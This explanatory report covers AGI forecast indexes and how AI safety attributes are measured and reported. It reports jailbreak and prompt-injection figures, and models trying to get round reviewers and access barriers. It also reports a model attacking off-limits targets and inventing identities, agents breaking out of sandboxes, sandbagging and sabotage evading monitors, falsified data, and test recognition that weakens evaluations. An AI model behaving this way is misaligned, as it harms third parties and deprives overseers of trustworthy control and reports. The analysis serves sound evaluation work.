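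Both dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave a median chance of 80 percent. Multiplying the panel's medians is only roughly valid, but it puts the chance of AGI by 2050 nearer 40 percent than 50. News stories that report "2050" as the experts' date overstate the panel's confidence.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) shows how far a definition can move a forecast date. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. It seems unlikely that they expected businesses to take 69 years to adopt machines that were better at everything. Sarma and colleagues report that a question's framing can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even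 when the definition stays the same.

Different definitions probably explain part of the twenty-year gap between Metaculus's forecast for general AI and the institute's forecast for AGI, but nobody can say how much. The definitions aren't even ordered by difficulty, since Metaculus requires robotics and the institute's panel doesn't. The forecasters are also different people. Sarma and colleagues find that substantial disagreement remains when forecasters share definitions and information, and that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone's record against.

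### Indexes made from forecasts

Some forecasters try to avoid the definition problem by asking about many smaller events and combining the answers. Metaculus' *AGI Readiness Index* scores how prepared the world will be if AGI arrives in 2030, from −100 to 100. Metaculus built it at a workshop in November 2024, where participants imagined they could ask an oracle three questions about the world just before AGI arrived in 2030. They debated the resulting questions, narrowed them down to eight, and then each distributed ten points among the eight as weights. In the preliminary results, two questions tied for first place. One was about laws requiring AI companies to follow their own safety policies, accept outside audits and be transparent, and the other was about a public list of AI safety incidents.

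The index is a weighted average of the forecasts. Each question also has a direction, depending on whether a "yes" would be good or bad news. Suppose a favourable outcome counts as 100 and an unfavourable one as −100, so that a forecast of 50 percent counts as zero. An index of zero could then mean that every forecast is 50 percent, or that half the safeguards are certain to be in place and the other half certain to be missing. A government should respond differently to these two situations, because more research might help with the first but only action will help with the second.

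One advantage of an average over a conjunctive question is that the average's expected value doesn't depend on how the events are related. If two laws each have a 50 percent chance of passing, the expected index is zero whether they would pass together or independently. But for the same reason, the index can't show how likely both laws are to pass, which is the number people need if readiness requires both.

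The oracle exercise also influences what goes into the index. Because participants were looking for questions to ask an oracle, they sought ones whose answers they didn't already know. This makes the index responsive to news, but a safeguard that everyone expected in 2024 would probably be left out, so the index wouldn't fall if that safeguard later collapsed.

Metaculus has a similar index for threats to American democracy, which rises when forecasters think that events such as keeping an opponent off the ballot have become more likely. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a mostly favourable blog post from Astral Codex Ten, explains that an ordinary democracy index can record only whether a government has cancelled elections, but forecasters can distinguish a 10 percent chance of cancellation from a 50 percent chance while there is still time to act. The index's expected level for 2027–2028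 peaked at 47 percent in late 2025 and then fell to 39 percent.

The main concern in the post is who chooses the questions. A group called Bright Line Watch selected them, and even a fair-minded group has to make choices that favour one side. For example, one question about bribery mentions payments through a cryptocurrency. Leaving this out would have made the index miss a form of corruption that has so far been particular to Republicans, but a critic can always ask whether the group searched as hard for the forms that Democrats prefer.

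Question choice distorts the index's past values even more. Metaculus started the index in 2025 and filled in values for 2021 to 2024 by checking which of the 2025 questions had already come true in those years. Suppose someone in 2025 lists ten abuses that seem newly possible, and three happen by 2027. The index rises from 0 to 30 percent, but the list omits abuses that were common in 2021 and have since stopped. The index would show a decline in democracy even if the total number of abuses had stayed the same.

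Astral Codex Ten expects this bias to fade as long as the questions stay fixed, because nobody in 2025 could tailor a list to the scandals of 2035. Keeping them fixed may be hard. The post counts 153 questions in the index, while Metaculus listed 40 in July 2026. The two counts may cover different things, but if questions were added or removed, index values from before and after the change are not comparable.

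### Forecasting each attribute separately

Forecasters can predict each attribute separately and then model how the attributes depend on each other, instead of predicting a single date or an average. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster's mid-year review, illustrates the first step by checking predictions made domain by domain, each with a low and a high end. One high-end prediction was that an AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of first-rate play. By mid-2026 this had clearly not happened. Because each prediction can fail separately, a forecaster can see which attribute they misjudged.

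A simple model of dependence assumes that a common cause, such as growth in computing power, speeds up or slows down every attribute. Suppose a fast world and a slow one are equally likely, and each of three attributes has an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2030 in the fast world and 20 percent in the slow one. Each attribute then has a 50 percent chance overall, as before. The chance that all three arrive is 51 percent in the fast world (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and under 1 percent in the slow one, which averages to 26 percent. That is about twice the 12.5 percent chance if the attributes were independent, and about half the 50 percent chance if they always arrived together.

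Forecasters can also use this model to account for partial progress. If the first attribute arrives, the chance of being in the fast world rises from 50 to 80 percent. The chance of each remaining attribute arriving by 2030 rises from 50 to 68 percent, and the chance of getting all three doubles to 52 percent. If the attributes were independent, the first one's arrival would not change the forecasts for the other two. So the more strongly four conditions are linked, the more meeting three of them should change the forecast for the fourth. People who define AGI differently can use the same model, because anyone who thinks robotics is irrelevant to AGI can drop it and recalculate.

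Realistic numbers for the links between attributes are hard to find. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and there is only one history of AI development from which to estimate how they are linked. The strong correlations between benchmarks don't help much, because they come from comparing existing models, whereas a forecaster needs to know whether planning is likely to arrive early if memory does. Most of the numbers would have to come from judgment, though a detailed simulation can make them look as if they had been measured.

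Splitting a question up also means that fewer forecasters answer each part. About 1,900 people have given a date for general AI on Metaculus, while a 2025 question there on when an AI would finish the puzzle game *The Talos Principle* without instructions had seven forecasts.

Even good forecasts for every benchmark would not resolve some of the disagreement about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that people who expect human-level AI before 2030 also tend to predict faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can predict the same gains and still expect human-level AI much later, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland's timelines and those of Mechanize, an AI company.

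## Which attributes of AI safety can be measured, and how have they moved?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and harder to trick into giving harmful help, but also harder to monitor. Whether the release was progress on safety therefore depends on which attribute of safety one considers.

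Researchers and developers track at least five parts, using very different kinds of evidence.

| Attribute | Main indicator | Who measures it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse | How long, or how often, attackers take to get forbidden help | Developers, security firms, the UK AI Security Institute | Once someone publishes an attack, others can copy it in minutes |
| Alignment of propensities | How often a model breaks rules or deceives people in tests | Mostly developers, with some outside testers | The model may recognise the test |
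| Monitorability | The share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches | Mostly developers | Testers usually have to provoke the misbehaviour first |
| Containment during testing | Incidents in which a system gets out of its test environment | Developers and their testing partners | Nobody can count the incidents that nobody noticed |
| Developers' practices | Experts' grades for policies and procedures | The Future of Life Institute | Graders mostly see what companies choose to disclose |

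### Safety scores that mostly measure capability

A safety score can also rise without any work on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this is likely to happen. The title is their term for presenting a gain in capability as an advance in safety.

Ren and colleagues gave each of 26 chat models a capability score using the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then calculated the rank correlation between these scores and the models' results on each safety benchmark, with results arranged so that higher always meant safer. They called any correlation below 0.40 low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

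| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, also used in research on supervising AI | 0.78 |
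| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |

On the first five benchmarks, a developer could expect a better safety score just from training a larger model, but on the last two, more capable models tended to behave worse. This suggests that scores on tests of moral knowledge rise with capability while scores on tests of propensity don't, though Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring, for each new benchmark, how its scores relate to capability.

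Even two measures of the same attribute can give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if it's right 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. One common measure of calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy, but another, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model always claims 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time, while another always claims 100 percent and is right 90 percent of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, yet the second gets the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.24, where lower is better).

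When an attribute correlates highly with capability, a rising score is poor evidence of safety work. The attribute can still matter for safety, because a model that understands instructions will cause fewer accidents whatever the reason. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

The study seems too harsh on research into supervising AI. GPQA is difficult so that researchers can test whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. The outcome of such an experiment need not measure capability, even though a model's score on GPQA does. The sample also ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time, which inflates the study's correlations just as it does those among capability benchmarks.

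Later evidence on resistance to misuse shows much less overlap with capability. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute reports that models' capability scores account for only about 10 percent of the variation in how well they resist attack. This is a correlation of about 0.3, which Ren and colleagues would have called low. Davies attributes the improvements in resistance to engineering effort rather than more intelligent models.

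### Resistance to misuse

A *jailbreak* is a way to get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. A *universal* jailbreak works across many such requests, so the time experts need to find one is a useful measure of how strong a model's safeguards are.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on two years of the institute's own tests. According to UKTN (2025), the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. Davies writes that for some models it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. But the experts eventually got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

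The strength of the safeguards depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Davies puts it at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. techUK, a trade association, also points to large differences between developers. An average over all developers and kinds of misuse would therefore describe almost no actual attack, and an attacker with a choice of models can use the one with the weakest safeguards.

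A model that takes 40 times as long to jailbreak isn't 40 times safer. A jailbreak that takes seven hours may deter someone acting on impulse, but a determined group can work on it for weeks. The measured time also depends on the skill of the experts attempting the jailbreak, who learn from each model they break.

More recent results come mostly from developers. Astra's main improvement is against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol resisted 96.23 percent of such attacks and Astra resisted 99.79 percent. Gray Swan, an outside security company, ran a different set of 1,810 attacks and allowed up to 15 attempts per scenario. At least one attempt succeeded an estimated 27 percent of the time against Sol and 8.5 percent against Astra.

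Part of the difference between OpenAI's figures and Gray Swan's comes from allowing repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 14 percent of the time. A 99 percent resistance rate therefore means little unless the tester also states how many attempts an attacker gets.

The choice of attacks can also favour the newer model. OpenAI built one of its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly on it, and Astra could do better without being harder to break with new attacks. To guard against this, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking system it hadn't used in Astra's training. It also ran tests in which the attacker adapted to the model's answers, and Astra again did better than earlier models.

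A single release can be more resistant to one kind of misuse and less resistant to another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports its best result yet on an external benchmark for prompt injection. But the model gave undesirable answers to simple harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

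### What the systems tend to do

Resistance to misuse concerns what other people can make a model do. Alignment tests look for things it does against the wishes of the people it's working for. On OpenAI's tests, Astra misbehaved much less than Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer that had refused an action | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
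| Attacked an off-limits target while stuck on a very hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in office software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

OpenAI wrote the first two tests after it had finished training Astra, so the training can't have targeted them. Their results are therefore better evidence of a general improvement than results on a test the developer had been working towards.

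OpenAI also gave both models 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had an AI monitor look for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without asking. The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's. But it flagged Astra more often than Sol for some kinds of misbehaviour, such as searching for login credentials.

The UK AI Security Institute got less encouraging results when it put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. In some runs it invented identities to win the trust of software developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

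This exercise resembles OpenAI's hacking test, where Astra never attacked the off-limits target. In both, the model is stuck on a hard problem and can make progress by going outside the task. The difference between 0 and 12 percent shows how much a reassuring result can depend on the details of a test, though the comparison isn't exact. Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, and it may attack only when it believes that it is. The institute is running further experiments to find out.

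### Whether anyone can see what the system is doing

Current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second AI system, the monitor, can read this text and warn people when the model seems to be planning something it shouldn't. Testers measure *monitorability* as the share of known misbehaviour that the monitor catches.

OpenAI tests monitors that have access to only the chain of thought, only the model's actions and answers, or everything. Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's finding that even the monitor with full access did worse on Astra than on Sol at most answer lengths. The monitor with access to only actions did better, according to Forkast, a trade publication.

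A model's actions are enough to reveal destructive behavior, such as deleting a database. They're much less useful for detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly at a task, because a deliberate failure can look the same as a genuine one. Astra could sandbag without getting caught when OpenAI instructed it to, and it could also get some sabotage tasks past the monitors. These tests measure what Astra can do when told to, so they don't show that it would hide anything unprompted.

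A loss of monitorability can also make alignment appear better than it is. In the test on past coding tasks, OpenAI used a monitor to judge the chain of thought for misbehaviour. Suppose two models misbehave equally often, but the monitor catches 80 percent of one model's misbehaviour and 40 percent of the other's. The second model would get half as many flags, about the same reduction as Astra's. Lower monitorability probably doesn't explain all of Astra's reduction, because Astra also did better on tests of what models did, such as attacking the off-limits target. But the drop in flags is weaker evidence of better alignment than it would be if monitorability had stayed the same.

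Part of the loss may result directly from greater capability. Astra can do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning, so the monitor can check only its actions. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the time horizon of its models without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. If this capability keeps growing, developers will have to work on monitoring just to keep it as effective as it is now.

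Astra's architecture is another possible but disputed reason that the model has become better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can repeat internal calculations without producing text. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture isn't the specific reason for the change. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

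Anthropic also reports weak evidence that its own model, Mythos 5.1, may be harder to monitor. The model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed.

### Containment and Anthropic's risk rating

Developers test dangerous abilities in a *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to keep the AI away from real systems, but sandboxes sometimes fail. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later investigated the incident. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic partner saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rates that case as low severity.

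Nobody has a good rate for sandbox escapes. More testing produces more incidents even if systems are no more likely to escape, and better detection produces more reports. A year with no reported escapes could mean that the sandboxes held or that nobody looked carefully. Anthropic does give a rate for a related problem, attempts by a model to get around restrictions during the company's own everyday use. The rate is under 0.01 percent of monitored responses, which could still mean nearly 10,000 cases in every hundred million responses.

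Incidents can change a company's assessment of risk even when its models' test scores improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, both rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. By 1 September, when Mythos 5.1 came out, the rating was "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributes the change to its greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

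Anthropic's risk rating got worse between the two generations, even though the automated audit score improved. The audit found less misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, though slightly more than in Opus 5. The earlier rating, very low risk, was for Fable 5, the general-access model of the same generation as Mythos 5. The incidents seem to have lowered Anthropic's confidence in its own evidence, which was probably the right response.

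The rating is ordinal and rather vague. Moving from "very low" to "low" might mean that Anthropic thinks the risk has doubled or that it has grown a hundredfold. Someone comparing the rating with another company's would also need to know whether both companies use the words the same way.

### Grading developers' practices

The safety of a system also depends on its developer's practices, such as letting outsiders test it or protecting employees who report problems. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on such practices. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Its 37 indicators cover six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling severe risks), existential safety (plans for controlling systems that match or exceed people), governance, and information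 sharing.

Seven experts read the evidence on each company and gave a letter grade for every domain assigned to them. They could weigh the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades with equal weight.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety |
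|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | D− | F |

Small differences can change a letter grade. A C+ corresponds to 2.3 points, and the institute appears to round down, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. Its fall from C+ to C may reflect a change too small to matter. xAI missed a D− by 0.05 points and got an F. The scores are more informative than the letters, but the institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

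The averages also hide the largest gap, which is between domains. In Anthropic's average, a B+ for information sharing offsets a D+ for existential safety, even though being open about a safety plan doesn't make up for lacking a good one. The experts called the industry's attempts at existential safety "entirely inadequate".

The winter and summer editions aren't fully comparable. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the winter edition covered eight companies. The institute kept 35 indicators from that edition, but in summer it added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and one expert joined the panel. Both new indicators belong to the current-harms domain, so a company's grade there could fall without any change in its conduct. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, the release of Astra and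 Anthropic's change of rating.

Companies' safety practices also progressed unevenly. Five of the companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if risks grew too high. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as the voluntary system eroding before governments have established a durable replacement. Companies' conduct can differ from their pledges, however. OpenAI, for example, paused a large training run in the summer and restarted it on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.

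eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the grades don't certify how safely any model behaves, and recommends using them to compare the companies as suppliers. The Future of Life Institute itself acknowledges that it can't verify most company claims, and that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. xAI, for example, didn't return the institute's survey this time, which counts against it directly and also leaves the experts with less to go on.

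Companies also score higher on some indicators for agreeing with a policy. One is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. A company could reject that call and still test its models carefully.

### Why safety is harder to score than capability

Tests can't prove that a model will never do harm, however many harmless answers it gives, although a single verified solution is enough to prove that it can solve a hard mathematics problem. If testers see no failures in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because a system with that rate would get through all *n* trials about 5 percent of the time. After 500 clean trials, the rate could be 0.6 percent, or 6,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is hard to arrange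 when nobody has thought of the worst situations. On 9 September, OpenAI added a similar warning to its account of Astra, saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

Measured misbehaviour can fall just because newer models detect more tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks and 2 percent of the tests it doesn't detect, but never in tests it detects. If it detects half of all tests, testers will measure a rate of 1 percent. If the next model detects 90 percent of tests, they will measure 0.2 percent and report a fivefold improvement, although the rate in real tasks is still 2 percent.

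Astra recognises tests more often than GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that in 41.1 percent of Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days for all its testing. Because Astra so often suspected a test, Apollo doesn't regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence either way.

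OpenAI checked whether models recognizing that they were being tested could explain the drop in serious flags on its coding tasks. When it excluded every task on which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than the other model. This makes it less likely that test recognition explains the improvement, but the check misses any suspicions a model didn't write down. Recognition can also make a model look less safe, if it takes risks because it assumes that nothing in the test is real.

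Developers also run most of these tests on their own products. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Opus 5 in-house, and OpenAI designed most of the tests on which Astra improved. Developers have the best access to the models, but they also choose what to test and when to stop. Both companies have published unfavorable results, including Astra's lower monitorability and Anthropic's worse risk rating, but outsiders can't know which tests a company tried and left out, and they often can't repeat the ones it published. Apollo, for instance, had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with GPT-5.5's rather than Sol's because it couldn't see Sol's chain of thought.

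## How should uneven advances in capability and safety be reported together?

In its Astra release, OpenAI raised capability and improved some attributes of safety but reduced monitorability. People mostly report such mixed results in one of four formats: a chart with capability on one axis and safety on the other, thresholds for separate areas of risk, a table of indicators, or a written synthesis. The right format depends on what the reader has to decide.

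A hypothetical AI system shows how much the choice matters. Testers score its ability in two dangerous fields from 0 to 100, and also score the safeguards against misuse of each ability.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | 40 | 50 |
| Safeguards against hacking misuse | 40 | 80 |
| Biological-weapons ability | 40 | 80 |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | 40 | 50 |
| **Average ability** | **40** | **65** |
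| **Average safeguards** | **40** | **65** |

Safeguards became much stronger against hacking, where ability grew by only 10 points, but hardly improved in biology, where ability doubled. Reporting only the averages would hide this mismatch, because both rose by 25 points and safety would seem to have kept pace with capability.

Averages of real scores can mislead in the same way. *DeepSight* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing model safety, scores 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the best overall score and the worst score for manipulation. GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but did best on risks from AI research and development.

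### A chart with two axes

In *Towards AI-45° Law*, a position paper from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) plot capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. They argue that the two should ideally improve at the same rate, which gives a 45-degree line. The "law" is a recommendation, not a pattern found in data.

A system below the diagonal has more capability than safety. Yang and colleagues place "red lines" far below the diagonal to mark irreversible and catastrophic outcomes. They take five red lines from an international series of dialogues on AI safety: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. A "yellow line" gives early warning before a system reaches the red lines.

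Yang and colleagues contend that safety lags far behind capability, but their chart is an illustration with no units on either axis, so the angle of a line on it has no meaning. The invented system moves along the diagonal, from 40 on both axes to 65 on both. If the testers had scored safeguards out of 50 instead of 100, the same progress would make a line at about 27 degrees, and safety would appear to be falling behind.

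Switching to percentage growth doesn't solve this. Between Sol and Astra, resistance to prompt injection rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. That is less than 4 percent growth in resistance, but an 18-fold drop in the failure rate. Both figures describe the same improvement, and the data don't determine which one to compare with capability.

A system can also remain dangerous when its capability and safety advance at equal rates. Suppose a system has a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 30, and both rise by 10 points a year. It satisfies the law every year, but the gap stays at 30 points, so the system never gets closer to the diagonal.

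The chart is most useful to someone deciding how to divide money or staff between capability and safety, because it presents safety as something to advance rather than as a check at the end. Later work has used it this way. *R²AI* (2025) restates the law as a call for safety and capability to "coevolve", and *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that improved at both after its developers trained it for both together. This is some evidence that the two needn't conflict, but it doesn't show that they improved at the same rate, which would again require measuring both in a common unit.

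### Turning the lines into zones

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) turns the red and yellow lines into tests for seven areas of risk. For each area, the researchers consider where a system would operate, who or what would cause the harm, and which abilities the harm would require. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line marks an outcome they consider intolerable.

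These lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model with routine monitoring. They must add stronger safeguards and control the release of a yellow model, and they must suspend development or release of a red one.

The July 2025 assessment covered 18 models and put none in the red zone. All were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, and most were yellow for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers couldn't rule out that most models were yellow. A developer learns much more from these separate ratings than from one point on a chart, and the zones can be assigned without the diagonal.

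The researchers still plotted capability against safety for some tests, and their hacking chart shows how hard it is to measure safety properly on an axis. The safety score is 1 minus the share of hacking challenges a model solved. Llama 3.1 8B solved none, so it got a perfect score of 1. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22.5 percent and got 0.775.

More capable models scored lower on this scale, and the researchers read this as an inherent trade-off between capability and safety. But solving hacking challenges is a capability, so the chart mostly shows that models that are good at other things are also good at hacking. Some real safeguards, such as monitoring users or restricting who gets access, wouldn't change the score.

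The capability axis has a different problem. The researchers normalised each benchmark from the worst model (0) to the best (1), so a model's position depends on which other models they tested. On GAIA, a test of practical assistance, scores ranged from 4.9 to 61.2 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60.0 percent became 0.98. If the sample had included a model that scored 90 percent, Claude's score would have become 0.65. The same model would have moved left on the chart, and its safety would have looked better relative to its capability.

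The hacking results also count against the diagonal. Models with capability scores below 0.4 solved almost no challenges, and the risk rose clearly only above 0.8. If other dangers follow this pattern, a system's need for safeguards will stay low for a long time and then rise steeply. A system that followed the diagonal would have more protection than it needed at first and too little later.

The same change can also make a model more dangerous in one area and somewhat less dangerous in another. Turning on step-by-step reasoning raised the share of hacking challenges that Qwen3-32B solved from 5 to 17.5 percent. In the self-replication test, it lowered the rate at which the model made far more copies of itself than the task needed, from 100 to 80 percent.

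Assigning a single zone to AI in general also requires a rule for combining the results of different models. The framework's summary puts most models in the green zone for self-replication and only some reasoning models in yellow. Its section on self-replication puts AI agents in general in the yellow zone, and one of its main examples, Qwen2.5-72B, isn't a reasoning model. Perhaps the summary is based on the majority of models and the section on the worst ones. A regulator would need to know which rule was used, because a single dangerous model may be enough to cause harm.

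*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), revisits five of the seven areas and also tests safeguards, with uneven results. One training method cut the shift that manipulation caused in models' opinions by up to 62 percent, but safety reminders gave only superficial protection against unsafe habits that agents picked up as they worked. The new overview table doesn't give zones, so readers can't easily tell whether any area has changed colour since July 2025.

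### Thresholds that call for safeguards

AI companies' policies compare safety with what each capability requires, so they don't need a common scale. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a *capability threshold*, based on what a model can do, from a *risk threshold*, based on how much risk is acceptable. Companies rely on capability thresholds partly because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), developers divide each category of threat into levels and specify the safeguards for each level.

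Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is at the High level if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. This distinction makes sense, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test.

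On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities. Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, had passed the first but not the second.

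These ratings show which safeguards each company must apply to each model. Readers can't use them to tell whether Astra is safer than Opus 5.5, because the companies define their thresholds differently and the two ratings concern different dangers.

Suppose a policy lets the developer release the invented system only if safeguards score at least 75 in every field where ability scores 70 or more. Hacking ability is 50, so the requirement doesn't apply there. Biological ability is 80 and the safeguards in that field score 50, so the developer can't release the system. Applying this rule doesn't require anyone to decide how many points of ability a point of safeguards is worth. If the testers scored safeguards out of 50 instead of 100, the requirement would become 37.5 and the system would score 25, so the developer still couldn't release it.

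This makes thresholds the best of the four formats for deciding whether to release a system, but they depend on someone testing the system in time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy then called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of further training. A capability could increase sharply between assessments, especially if users found a better way to draw it out.

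Thresholds also depend on who sets them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that "society or AI developers" are willing to accept, and the two may accept different amounts. Under a voluntary policy, the developer chooses the threshold, judges whether the model has passed it and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. It can also rewrite the policy, as several companies did when they weakened their pledges to pause.

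Finally, a threshold can protect only against a danger that somebody has listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies between 8 and 35 percent. One framework got zero for identifying unknown risks because it included no procedure for finding new kinds of danger before release. A report that shows a safeguard in place for every listed threshold may omit the most important danger.

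### Indicators and when to act on them

Governments usually face a different decision, which is when to revisit their plans. For this, Sarma and colleagues, of the American research organisation RAND, propose a table of five indicators: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, economic usefulness, investment in computing power, and capabilities that matter for national security. Each row gives the current status, something to monitor and the dispute that progress would help to settle. For example, if AI took over more of AI research, that would help show whether AI can speed up its own development.

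Sarma and colleagues advise against treating these indicators as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people will dispute what crossing one means, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. They point out that AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

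That last observation could also support the opposite conclusion. If governments do little about a milestone when they haven't agreed on a response, agreeing on one beforehand might help. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends that public institutions adopt "if-then" rules under which certain capabilities or incidents automatically lead to stricter limits on access, outside review or suspension.

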